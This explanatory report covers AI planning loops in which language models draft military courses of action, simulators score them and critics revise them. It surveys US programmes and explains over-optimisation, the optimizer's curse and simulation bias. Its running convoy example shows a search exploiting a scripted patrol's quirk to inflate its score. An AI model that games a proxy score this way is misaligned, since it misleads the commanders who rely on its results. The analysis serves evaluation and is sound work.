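# AI that writes, simulates and revises military plans, and the risk of fitting the plan to the simulator

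## How the plan–simulate–revise cycle works

In the plan–simulate–revise cycle, an AI system writes a military plan. Today this system is usually a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. A simulator then computes what happens when forces carry out the plan against an enemy. A second AI component, the critic, reads the plan or its simulated result and proposes changes, and the changed plan goes back into the simulator. Planners call each candidate plan a course of action. GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), an audit for the US Congress, defines that term as any sequence of activities that a person or unit may follow, though in practice a course of action states who does what, where and when.

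The cycle is attractive mainly because it can get through so many plans. Bob Chalmers, who leads a warfare analysis section at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), compares it to a commander asking the staff for three plans and having them talk through each one. An AI could do this "over thousands of variations instead of a few", Chalmers says in APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*.

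Repeating the cycle is useful only if a plan that improves in the simulator also does better in reality. Researchers call the extent to which improvements carry over transfer. Transfer is not guaranteed, because a revision can raise a plan's simulated result either by making the plan better or by fitting it more closely to the simulator, and planners cannot tell which from the result alone.

### How a staff plans by hand

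Armies used a slower version of this cycle long before computers. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, and the commander's decision.

In mission analysis, as described in the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a handbook for staff officers, the staff works through the order from the headquarters above, lists the tasks it states or implies, counts the forces available, notes what the unit must or must not do, and separates facts from assumptions. The staff may keep an assumption if it is likely to be true and planning cannot continue without it, and leaders then treat it as a fact. The handbook warns that an unstated assumption is often more dangerous than a stated one that turns out to be wrong. This warning also applies to simulators,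 which contain many assumptions that nobody on the staff wrote down.

The staff then develops a few courses of action. If time is very short, the commander may order just one, play it through mentally and hand it back for refinement. Otherwise the staff wargames each candidate in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, with an officer playing the enemy. When the two sides' moves collide, somebody or something has to decide the result. Wargamers call this adjudication, and CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* treats rules for it as a necessary part of any wargame. Finally, the staff compares the candidates, often scoring them on qualities such as tempo or ease of supply, and the commander chooses.

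Captain Schuler, then an instructor, wrote in Fort Leonard Wood's *War Gaming* (2025) that the analysis of courses of action is the least understood step in US Army planning and that units seldom practise it. Schuler could find no casualty tables that the Army had designated as standard for staffs. Veterans of a given type of war used to draw on their experience to overrule a game's results, but few officers now have experience of large-scale combat. So the fair comparison for an automated cycle is a rushed staff using improvised rules, which is a fairly low bar.

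### Wargames and simulations

In a wargame, people make decisions and then have to respond to the consequences. A simulation, in the Pentagon usage that GAO follows, is a way of running a model over time and needs no players. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes much confusion about AI planning.

*Wargaming and Combat Modeling for Analysis* (Appleget, 2019) describes how computers first took over the bookkeeping of wargames, such as movement rates, lines of sight, fuel and ammunition. By the early 1970s they could replace the players too. These "closed-loop" simulations could play out 30, 60 or even 90 days of ground combat with no human input after someone started the program. Very simple rules replaced commanders: attack if you outnumber the enemy by more than three to one, or drive from A to B and shoot at any enemy vehicle you can identify.

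Automation made it possible to run the same battle many times and see the spread of outcomes. But Army analysts judged the automated decisions too crude for a complete assessment of combat. Two of the Army's analysis centres therefore had people wargame the possible courses of action, chose one, and then scripted it into the simulation. *A Computer-Assisted Multi-Domain Operations Wargaming Concept* (Muurmans, Bezemer and Toubman, 2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that wargames involve too much creativity and too few repetitions to give reproducible numbers, while simulations may well give them.

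The plan–simulate–revise cycle uses the simulation to help choose the plan, whereas simulations used to measure plans that people had already chosen. Advocates can argue that a language model is a far better substitute commander than a three-to-one rule, which may be true but needs testing, because a more fluent opponent is not necessarily more realistic.

### A convoy goes through the cycle

In an invented example, ten trucks must carry water and fuel from a depot to a camp before 06:00. An enemy patrol moves around the valley between the depot and the camp. The trucks can take a short road through the valley or a longer one along the ridge, and the two roads meet at a bridge.

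*Intent.* The commander states in writing that at least eight trucks should reach the camp by 06:00, and that they should avoid the patrol rather than fight it.

The language model writes three candidate courses of action. In the first, all ten trucks take the valley road at midnight. In the second, all ten take the ridge road at midnight. In the third, five trucks take each road.

Before a simulator can run a plan written in English, something has to convert it into routes, speeds, departure times and rules for what the drivers do if they meet the enemy. In the design by Muurmans and colleagues, a language model acts as referee. It takes the player's typed plan, writes a plan for the enemy, and passes both to a "Sim Router", which converts them into the inputs that each connected simulator needs. The designers check the format of the model's output before using it, because language models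 still make mistakes in logic. But a format check will not catch a misreading. If "wait at the bridge until it is clear" becomes "wait ten minutes", the simulator will still run and return a result for the wrong plan.

The simulator runs each plan 400 times against a simulated opponent, which may be a fixed script, a trained program or another language model. In this example, a script controls the patrol. Runs of the same plan differ because of chance events, such as a truck breaking down, the patrol setting out late or a sentry looking the other way. These differences add sampling noise to the measured success rate, and the noise shrinks as the number of runs grows. If a plan succeeds in 68% of 400 runs, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate that endless runs would give) is the square root of 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 400, or about 2.3 percentage points. Quadrupling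 the number of runs would halve the standard error.

The cycle needs a single score to rank plans. In this example, the score is the percentage of runs that succeed, minus twice the average number of trucks lost per run. The valley road gets 54, the split convoy 59 and the ridge road 66. This score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the commander's actual goal of getting supplies to the camp on a real night.

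*Critique, revision and replay.* The critic reads the records of the failed ridge-road runs and finds that many convoys met the patrol at the bridge, so it suggests leaving forty minutes later. The language model rewrites the plan, the simulator runs it another 400 times, and the score goes up. The critic then finds that the patrol always turns round at the bridge. It suggests that the trucks stop just short of it and cross once the patrol has gone, and the score goes up again.

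| Ridge-road plan | Success in simulator | Trucks lost (average) | Score | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at midnight | 68% | 1.0 | 66 | 60% |
| Leave forty minutes later | 78% | 0.5 | 77 | 70% |
| Also wait near the bridge | 92% | 0.5 | 91 | 55% |

The figures in the last column are also invented, and the planners would never see them. Suppose that the real patrol sometimes crosses the bridge and continues up the ridge road, where it now finds ten parked trucks. The later departure raised the success rate by ten points both in the simulator and in reality. The wait near the bridge helped only in the simulator, because it relied on the patrol following its script. In reality, it made the plan worse than the one the staff started with.

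The gap in the bottom row, 92% against 55%, is simulator error, the lasting difference between a plan's average result in the simulator and its expected result in reality. A million more runs would narrow the uncertainty in the 92% to within a tenth of a percentage point, but they wouldn't reduce the gap. Over-optimisation occurs when a search keeps raising the simulator score after real performance has stopped rising or begun to fall, as happened between the second row and the third.

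A stopping rule ends the search, perhaps after twenty rounds or once five revisions in a row have failed to raise the score by a point. Neither rule uses any information about the plan beyond its score, so neither would have stopped the search at the best version of the convoy plan.

At the approval stage, a commander reads the winning plan and accepts or rejects it. An officer who sees a tidy plan and a score of 91 might not ask why the patrol always turns back at the same place, though one who knows the area might. People also can't check every run behind that score, because spending a minute on each of the 8,000 runs in a twenty-round search would take more than 130 hours.

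Existing systems cover different parts of this cycle. Johns Hopkins APL used a language model to do the analyst's work of writing the concept, coding it into a simulator and studying the output. *IFPV* (2026) uses one closed loop to interpret the commander's intent, write candidate plans, simulate them against an adversary and run numerical checks.

### Where something else stands in for the war

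The cycle replaces reality at three places, and a different error can enter at each.

The simulator's rules stand in for the physical world. They set how fast trucks climb a wet road, how far away a sentry can hear an engine, and how often a shot hits. If the rules cover sight but not sound, trucks behind a ridge are undetectable. The search will then drift towards plans that park trucks there, without anyone intending it, because those plans score well.

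The simulated opponent stands in for an enemy who thinks, and the patrol's fixed turning point is an error in simulating that enemy. Errors of this sort are probably the hardest to remove, since a real enemy has every reason to do what the planner did not expect. Park and colleagues point out that, in general, manoeuvre plans based on a wrong forecast of the enemy's course of action may fail to reach their objectives. A human staff runs this risk too, but it usually makes its bad forecast once, whereas the cycle tunes the plan to that forecast in every round.

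The score and the critic stand in for the commander's judgement. A score that counts trucks but not cargo will favour plans that use half-empty trucks, because they climb faster. A critic can misinterpret a replay and attribute the result to the wrong cause, or rate a plan highly because it resembles the doctrine manuals in its training data.

Officers have already met errors of this kind. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written by instructors and students for Small Wars Journal, describes a November 2025 exercise in which a language model refereed a wargame for two groups of sixteen students. The groups got through nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand managed one or two. But the officers had to make the enemy deadlier when the model underestimated the density of the enemy's missile salvoes, correct loss estimates that were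 too optimistic, and insist that supply units stay put unless ordered to move. Earlier versions of the set-up had unacceptably favoured the players' own side. The account comes from people who want the Army to adopt the method, which makes its list of corrections more credible than its praise. It shows that people can catch such errors when they stop for a minute or so after every turn, but an automated cycle saves time largely by leaving out those stops.

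Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this danger. Programme records show which stand-ins each armed force relies on and what anyone has checked about them. Statistics explains why the top-scoring plan tends to disappoint even when the errors favour no particular plan. Experiments that score AI plans in a simulator take its rules as given, while tests of simulated opponents and AI critics examine the other two stand-ins directly. Recorded cases of exploitation show how a search uses a flaw it has found. Only comparisons with real flight and real battles test all three stand-ins at once, and these are scarce. The most direct remedy is a held-out simulator, which is a second simulator or opponent used only to test the finished plan, never to revise it. In the convoy case, even testing the plan against a patrol with a different habit would have exposed the trick at the bridge.

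### Searching for a plan and training an agent

Some of this evidence comes from systems that revise plans, and some from systems that learn by practice, so it matters how they differ.

Revising a plan is a search that may try a few dozen versions or a few thousand. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the plan changes. The plan is a document that an officer can read, question and correct.

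Reinforcement learning changes the program itself. An agent, a program that chooses actions one after another, drives the convoy in the simulator and receives a reward, which serves as the score. After each batch of attempts, the training method adjusts the agent's internal numbers to make choices that led to high reward more likely. This commonly takes hundreds of thousands or millions of attempts. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for any situation, such as slowing down when a patrol is 800 metres ahead. The policy is stored as a large set of numbers that nobody can read as they would read an order. Park and colleagues consider this a serious drawback of end-to-end learning systems in military use, where officers must be able to justify a decision.

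Both methods try to raise a score that a simulator produces, so a flaw in the simulator can mislead both. How far a result about one applies to the other depends on the flaw. A trained agent gets far more attempts and acts in much smaller steps, so it can find by chance a quirk in the simulated physics that no written plan would trigger. A language model starts from plans that resemble human ones, which probably keeps it away from the strangest exploits, at least in the early rounds. But its critic can read the replays, and one reading is enough to find a pattern as obvious as the patrol's turn at the bridge.

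## What armed forces have built and what they report

US military programmes use both methods: revising written plans and training agents. They differ mainly in which parts of the cycle they automate. Some automate only the writing of plans or only the simulation, while a few aim to automate everything up to the commander's approval. Most of the public information about them comes from the agencies and companies that run them.

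### Deep Green and SCEPTER

In the late 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, set out to build much of this cycle in a programme called Deep Green. According to ISI, a research institute that worked on Deep Green, the name alludes to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

In Deep Green, people were to write the plans. AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* describes how a commander would sketch a course of action on a screen while explaining it aloud, and software called Commander's Associate would turn the sketch and speech into something a computer could run. A simulator called Blitzkrieg would then combine both sides' options and work out how the fight could go. Older combat models calculated a spread of likely losses when two forces met, whereas Blitzkrieg would generate separate futures. In one, a side might collapse quickly,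 while in another it might pull back and leave the enemy to decide whether to pursue.

Crystal Ball was the component most relevant to transfer, because it would have checked Deep Green's forecasts against reality, at least once the operation had begun. It would compare incoming reports with the futures that Blitzkrieg had generated, update the likelihood of each, and warn the staff when a good outcome was becoming less likely. The designers also wanted it to learn from those reports and predict better. The speed target was to analyse three options for each side in under 30 minutes by the end of the first phase, and in three minutes by the end of the third.

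Colonel John Surdu, who managed Deep Green, contrasted it with research on computers that generate options for people to choose from. DARPA's later programme, SCEPTER, generates the options itself. According to DARPA's *SCEPTER*, the software tries out courses of action in simplified combat models that have up to 10,000 agents and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time. A simulated day of fighting therefore takes between one and nine seconds. A few of the best plans then go to detailed simulators that the military already trusts, and to human reviewers. Because people can check so few plans, DARPA is also developing tools that assess plans against measurable standards.

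Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* describes how three contractors are trying to make the search manageable. Charles River Analytics combines experts' rules of thumb with machine learning. Parallax Advanced Research has experts draw a battle as a flowchart of events, assigns positive or negative values to the situations in it, and uses an algorithm to look for the best paths. A retired Air Force master sergeant drafted one scenario with almost a thousand events. BAE Systems runs existing military simulators and uses the data to build a simpler, faster copy. BAE's Marco Pravia acknowledged that deciding which details the copy can leave out is a judgement call for human experts.

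BAE's approach therefore searches for plans in an approximation of the detailed simulator, which is itself a model of war. Running a plan in the detailed simulator can reveal that it exploits a flaw in the approximation, but probably not if the simulator has the same flaw.

### GenWar, SAGE and WarMatrix

SCEPTER deals with the slowness of detailed simulators. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has worked on a different problem, that hardly anyone can operate them. Specialists often need a month or more to set up one scenario in the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), which is widely used across the US military. According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools*, Kelly Diaz, who manages the laboratory's GenWar programme, took a week of AFSIM training and still couldn't do anything with it.

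GenWar lets a user describe a plan in plain English, which a language model translates into inputs for AFSIM. AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies* reports that results come back within about a minute. AFSIM computes the outcome and rejects nonsensical inputs. Andrew Mara, who heads national security analysis at the laboratory, said the AI therefore couldn't land sixteen aircraft on the moon. But if the language model misread an order and the result was physically possible, AFSIM would still run it.

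In GenWar, people still revise the plans. Kevin Mather, who leads the effort, described a planner who watches a result, thinks it looks wrong, rewinds the clock and tries something else. This is already a fast cycle of planning, simulating and revising, with a human critic. Johns Hopkins APL says in its announcement of the GenWar Lab that AI players "will also be able to propose and test their own moves", which would let software write and test plans while analysts work alongside it.

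The developers are fairly open about the limits. Diaz said that conventional simulation studies, which take three to twelve months, offer a very different level of detail. Mather said it is hard to know how well language models can imitate American players, and that how well they can imitate a real adversary is a "much harder question."

SAGE, the laboratory's Strategic AI Gaming Engine, uses chatbots in place of human players. In its simplest form, it simulates a meeting of the National Security Council, with chatbots in some or all of the seats. Chatbots can also play a human player's staff, foreign governments, enemy leaders or the referee. When they play every part, SAGE can run hundreds of games in days, and people then look for patterns in the results.

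James Miller, an assistant director at the laboratory and a former undersecretary of defense, admitted that the all-AI mode "loves to go off the rails". He argued that even the crazier outcomes can give people something to think about, and Mara said the aim was to find possibilities worth a closer look, not "the answer". These are reasonable arguments for using SAGE to brainstorm, but they would be poor arguments for an automatic planner, because its score would count outcomes that are useful only for making a human reader think. Patterns that recur across hundreds of games are not much reassurance either, because if the same language model plays every part, its tendencies will recur too.

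The Air Force has given people a larger role. It first used a system called WarMatrix in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026 and had more than 150 participants. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), in those two weeks they completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time, and physics-based models helped to decide the results. WarMatrix speeds up the analysis around a human wargame, while human judgement stays central to planning and adjudication. The Air Force does not report using WarMatrix to search over possible plans.

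### Planning tools for headquarters

As described, Thunderforge comes closest to the full cycle of writing, simulating and revising plans. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach arm in Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead the project together with Anduril and Microsoft, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). The system is meant to draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages and risks, according to DefenseScoop (2025). MeriTalk, a trade news site, quotes the contract announcement as saying that AI agents will simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". The announcement does not specify how much a human planner does between these steps.

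Thunderforge's first users were Indo-Pacific Command, which runs US forces in the Pacific, and European Command. In spring 2025, only weeks after the contract award, Indo-Pacific Command was holding Pacific Sentry, an exercise that helps its component forces get certified as ready for combat. Bob Stephenson of the command told Defense One (2025) that the staff had used AI tools in the first half of the exercise and were about to combine reasoning models with Thunderforge's simulation and assessment of courses of action.

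The only figure on Thunderforge's performance comes from its vendor, Scale AI. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising an e-book, Scale AI promises to cut planning time by 36% and refers to results from Thunderforge at the two commands. It doesn't say which tasks it timed, how many planners took part, or what they used before. The figure is also ambiguous, because planning 36% faster, as in the headline, would cut planning time by only about 26%, not the 36% promised in the text. The Pentagon does not seem to have published its own figure.

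The U.S. Army is testing a comparable tool, COA-GPT, which uses a language model to generate and compare courses of action. Leaders can show the software what they intend by drawing on a shared map. Army researchers took it to a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, aiming to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026) came out halfway through the experiment and gives no results.

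### The January 2026 strategy

Scattered projects like these became department-wide policy on 9 January 2026, when a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered seven "pace-setting projects" in AI. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decisions ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, Ender's Foundry, is to speed up AI-enabled simulation. The two would fit together naturally, though the memo does not say that Agent Network's plans will run in Ender's Foundry's simulations.

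Ender's Foundry also includes "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops", a phrase the memo doesn't explain. Presumably simulations would inform the development of weapons and the conduct of operations, and experience from both would be used to update the simulations. Using data from operations to correct the simulator would revive the check that Crystal Ball was meant to provide. Without that correction, the simulator's errors would affect operations if its results were used there.

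Under the memo, users were to demonstrate each project within six months, or by early July. On 25 June, the department unveiled Agent Network with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. Human-supervised agents would support operational planning and "predictive targeting", MeriTalk reported. The Pentagon stressed that the network makes no targeting or strike decisions, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the project, plans to build a common framework for agents first and deploy some targeting agents within the first year, according to its timeline.

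In an August commentary, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote that the department had missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations and had made no statements about the projects' status. This slightly overstates the department's silence, given the June announcement, although launching a project is not the same as demonstrating it. Less progress is visible on Ender's Foundry, for which the CDAO website still carried the January description and no results in September 2026. On 18 November, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said, in an announcement published by Soldier Systems (2026), that existing programmes would continue without interruption.

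Kane and Chaudhry describe how US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. Ranking targets is a different task from writing a plan, testing it against a simulated enemy and revising it. Their account involves no simulator, so it provides no evidence about that cycle.

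### Opponents that learn

One remedy for a simulated enemy with fixed habits, like the convoy's patrol, is to let the enemy learn too. A US small-business solicitation, reproduced by G2Xchange, calls for an AI engine that does this through self-play. The engine would play both sides in a high-fidelity simulation, improving each against the other, without assuming what tactics the enemy will use.

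The solicitation calls for approximate Nash equilibria in large zero-sum games with imperfect information. In these games, one side's gain is the other's loss, and neither side sees everything the other is doing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

In a smaller version of the convoy problem, again with invented numbers, the convoy and the patrol each choose the valley or the ridge. The convoy succeeds 40% of the time if they choose the same road and 90% if they choose different ones. If the simulated patrol is scripted to always watch the valley, the best plan is to take the ridge, which succeeds 90% of the time in the simulator. Once the patrol learns this and moves to the ridge, the rate drops to 40%. At equilibrium, each side picks a road by tossing a coin. The convoy then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 ×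 0.9, or 65%, and the patrol can't lower that rate by changing its strategy.

The equilibrium plan scores worse than the plan tuned to the script, but the convoy can rely on getting at least that score against any patrol in the game. This guarantee is the main reason to use self-play, but it covers only moves that the simulator can represent. Self-play can therefore reduce errors in the simulated opponent, but not errors in the physics or the scoring. In a large game, the engine would also find only an approximate equilibrium, which a clever enemy might still exploit somewhat.

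The solicitation's most important test is whether the system can defeat experienced red teams, the people who play the enemy in exercises. The solicitation also requires plans that commanders can understand, made from familiar elements of military doctrine, and rules out a single large neural network. These requirements would address the complaint that officers cannot read a trained policy the way they read an order.

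A Marine Corps tournament called Mindgame, scheduled for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, will pit service members against an AI from the company Strategy Robot in the commercial simulation Command Professional Edition. The organisers say the AI uses game theory to generate, evaluate and adapt courses of action as the game unfolds (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). Human players can be inventive in ways that a script cannot, so the tournament should be a decent test of the AI's play. But both sides will play under the same software's rules, so winning by exploiting a quirk in those rules would teach a human player nothing about war.

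| Programme | Who or what writes the plan | What plays it out | Who or what revises it | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Green | Commander and staff | Blitzkrieg | Commander and staff, prompted by software | Design from the 2000s |
| SCEPTER | Search software | Simplified models, then trusted simulators | Search software | Research |
| GenWar | People, with AI players to come | AFSIM | People | In use |
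| SAGE, all-AI mode | Language models | Language models | No automatic revision reported | Test version |
| WarMatrix | People | Physics-based models and human referees | People | First used March 2026 |
| Thunderforge | AI agents and planners | Automated wargaming | AI agents and planners | Prototype |
| Self-play solicitation | Learning software | High-fidelity simulator | Learning software | Request to companies |

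People make the final decision in the systems that armed forces have tried. These programmes are all American, so they are not evidence of what China's armed forces have built.

### The DASH trials

The most detailed figures on AI-written plans come from three Air Force experiments in 2025 called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools, which battle managers then used on simulated problems. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

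In DASH-2, human staff and AI tools worked out how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, a rate about 400 times higher (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). But he said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Their faults were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and a hurried reviewer is most likely to miss faults of this kind.

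The Department of War gives a more favorable account. It says the software was about as accurate as humans, and that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true, since human plans also have faults. But the same error rate is harder to manage at this volume. If 30% of 6,000 solutions are invalid, someone has to find 1,800 bad ones, whereas a staff that writes three plans has at most three to find.

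In DASH-3, six industry teams and one Air Force team tested tools with American, British and Canadian operators on problems that included long-range strikes and moving aircraft between bases. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options people produced. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the machines were up to 90% faster and could produce a plan in under a minute. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that the Air Force itself evaluated the plans and found that at least one of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans.

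The gap between 97% for the best tool and 48% for the human teams is large, and would still be large if the tool's true figure were ten points lower. But this compares the best machine with typical human performance, and Henley gives no rates for the other tools. Henley also does not say how many plans the evaluators judged, what made a plan viable, or whether the evaluators knew which plans came from machines. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. This is a more modest claim than 97% viability, though it may refer to different tools.

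The organisers did not fully build weather into the DASH series because of limits in the simulation, so people announced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The general's example of a fault in the DASH-2 plans was choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. A simulator without weather could not have penalised that fault, so an automated cycle would have had no feedback prompting it to correct the plan. In DASH, human experts could notice the fault because they judged the plans themselves.

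DASH mainly tested the first step of the cycle, writing plans. Accounts of the trials describe people judging the machines' suggestions, but no critic that rewrites a plan after each simulated run. So the high rate of viable plans shows that AI can write good first drafts for well-defined problems. The trials did not test whether twenty rounds of automatic revision would make those drafts better or worse in reality.

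### What the programmes count as success

The published figures measure how fast software produces plans, how many it produces, and how highly experts rate them. Programme managers have mostly asked for the same things. Aaron Kofford, a DARPA programme manager, told Breaking Defense that military planners would judge whether SCEPTER was helping them or wasting time. The self-play solicitation calls for wins against red teams, which is a harder test than an expert's opinion because the opponent fights back.

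The January strategy puts speed first. It orders monthly reports on how quickly each project deploys its tools and how long its operational cycles take, and it argues that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". This makes some sense, since a plan that arrives after the battle is useless and slow approval can keep good tools from the people who need them. But the department would also rely on testing to find out if its simulator gave misleading results.

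The memo calls for measures of "mission impact" and states that future funding will depend mainly on these measures and on how much people use the systems. It doesn't define mission impact, which could cover results in real operations or could come to mean hours saved in a headquarters.

The plan that has convoys wait near the bridge would probably have done well on every measure these programmes have published. To find its weakness, staff would have to record the simulator's forecast before operations began, then compare it with the number of convoys that got through. None of the published figures, from Deep Green's planning targets to the DASH trial results, includes that comparison.

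## Why choosing the best-scoring plan overstates it

Without such comparisons, nobody can say how far the scores in these programmes are from reality. But if planners try many plans and pick the one with the highest score, they should expect it to do worse in reality than its score suggests. This holds even if the simulator underrates plans as often as it overrates them, because the winning plan has usually come top partly on merit and partly because the simulator overrated it.

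### A model of the winning plan

Suppose that each plan has a real value V, which is its average result in real operations, and that the simulator's figure for it is off by an error E. The cycle only ever sees the score:

S = V + E

Measure everything relative to the average plan, so that V and E both have a mean of 0. Suppose also that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with a variance of 1 for V and σ² for E, and that they are independent, so that a plan's real quality tells you nothing about the simulator's error on it. Then:

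expected real value, given the score = S ÷ (1 + σ²)

The scores have a variance of 1 + σ², and real differences between plans contribute 1 of it. So on average, only 1 ÷ (1 + σ²) of a plan's lead over the others is real. If σ = 1, the simulator's errors vary as much as the plans do, and half of a lead is real on average.

The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, the highest of 100 averages 2.51, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. With σ = 1, scores are √2 times as spread out as real values, so multiplying these averages by √2 gives the second column below. Halving the second column gives the third.

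| Plans tried | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected real value | Real value of the best plan tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In this model, going from 10 plans to 1,000 roughly doubles the overstatement, from 1.09 to 2.29, but it also roughly doubles the winning plan's real value.

How much the overstatement matters depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value from the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option. With 1,000 plans, these gaps are 2.29 and 1.34. A commander deciding whether to attack needs to know about the overstatement, but one who has to attack anyway just needs the best available plan, which the score still helps to find.

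### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. It showed that if you pick the option with the highest estimated value, you should expect its true value to be lower than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is overestimated by 0.85 on average.

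The effect is weaker when the options differ more in true value. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the expected disappointment as 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 73% to 98%. The original paper had put the disappointment at 0.22 and 0.00 because of an error in the simulation model, which a consultant noticed.

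Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. It also reports that in the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The jar auctions are better evidence of overpayment because the jar's value is known. The Alaska figures show that the winners bid far more than their closest rivals, but not whether they lost money.

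The standard correction is to shrink each score towards the average, using what you know about the usual quality of plans. In the model above, this means dividing each score by 1 + σ². If σ is the same for every plan, shrinking lowers the winner's score but doesn't change which plan wins.

Correcting for the simulator's error can change which plan ranks first if the simulator is less reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose a conventional plan scores 3 and the simulator handles such plans well, with σ² = 0.25. Its expected real value is 3 ÷ 1.25, or 2.4. An unusual plan scores 4, but σ² is 3 for plans of that sort, so its expected real value is only 1, and the conventional plan is the better choice. Planners need an estimate of σ to make this correction, and they can't get one from the simulator alone.

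### More runs help with only part of the error

The error E combines sampling noise with simulator error, and extra runs reduce only the noise. If simulator error has a standard deviation of b across plans, a single run has a standard deviation of s, and each plan gets m runs, then:

σ² = b² + s² ÷ m

Suppose the plans' real success rates and the simulator's errors each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For a plan that succeeds about half the time, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 10 points with 25 runs, 2.5 points with 400 runs and half a point with 10,000. The share of a plan's lead that is real is then 33%, 48% and just under 50%, and more runs cannot raise it above 50%.

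Planners can remove the effect of lucky runs by running the winning plan again with fresh random numbers. If the plan scored 30 points above average after 25 runs, they should expect it to score about 20 points above average in a long rerun, and to be about 10 points above average in reality. The rerun removes only half of the overstatement, but it looks like a careful check, so planners may accept the 20-point lead as real.

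They should also give every plan they rank the same number of runs. *Decision System Engineering* cites a study of Pennsylvania schools in which six of the 50 top scorers were among the smallest 3% of schools, four times as many as you would expect if size made no difference. Small schools have more variable averages, so they are over-represented at both the top and the bottom. Likewise, if a cycle gives some plans fewer runs than others, those plans will tend to be over-represented at the top of the list.

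Robotics researchers have a formal version of the problem. They often train a policy in a simulator and then run it on a real machine. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the simulation optimisation bias as follows. Let θ be the policy's adjustable settings and ξ the physical conditions, such as masses and friction. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's performance in those conditions, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average performance over n simulators whose conditions the researchers draw at random. Then:

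bias = average of [max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of [average of J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

The left-hand term is the best score a search can find using n simulators, averaged over which simulators it happens to get. The right-hand term is the best performance any policy can really achieve across all conditions.

Suppose a convoy's valley plan succeeds 70% of the time and its ridge plan 50% in half of all possible conditions. In the other half, the figures are reversed, so each plan averages 60% overall. If planners use one simulator, the better plan scores 70% whichever conditions it represents, a bias of 10 points. If they average each plan's scores across two randomly drawn simulators, the best average is 70% when both represent the same conditions and 60% when they differ. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected best score is 65% and the bias drops to 5 points.

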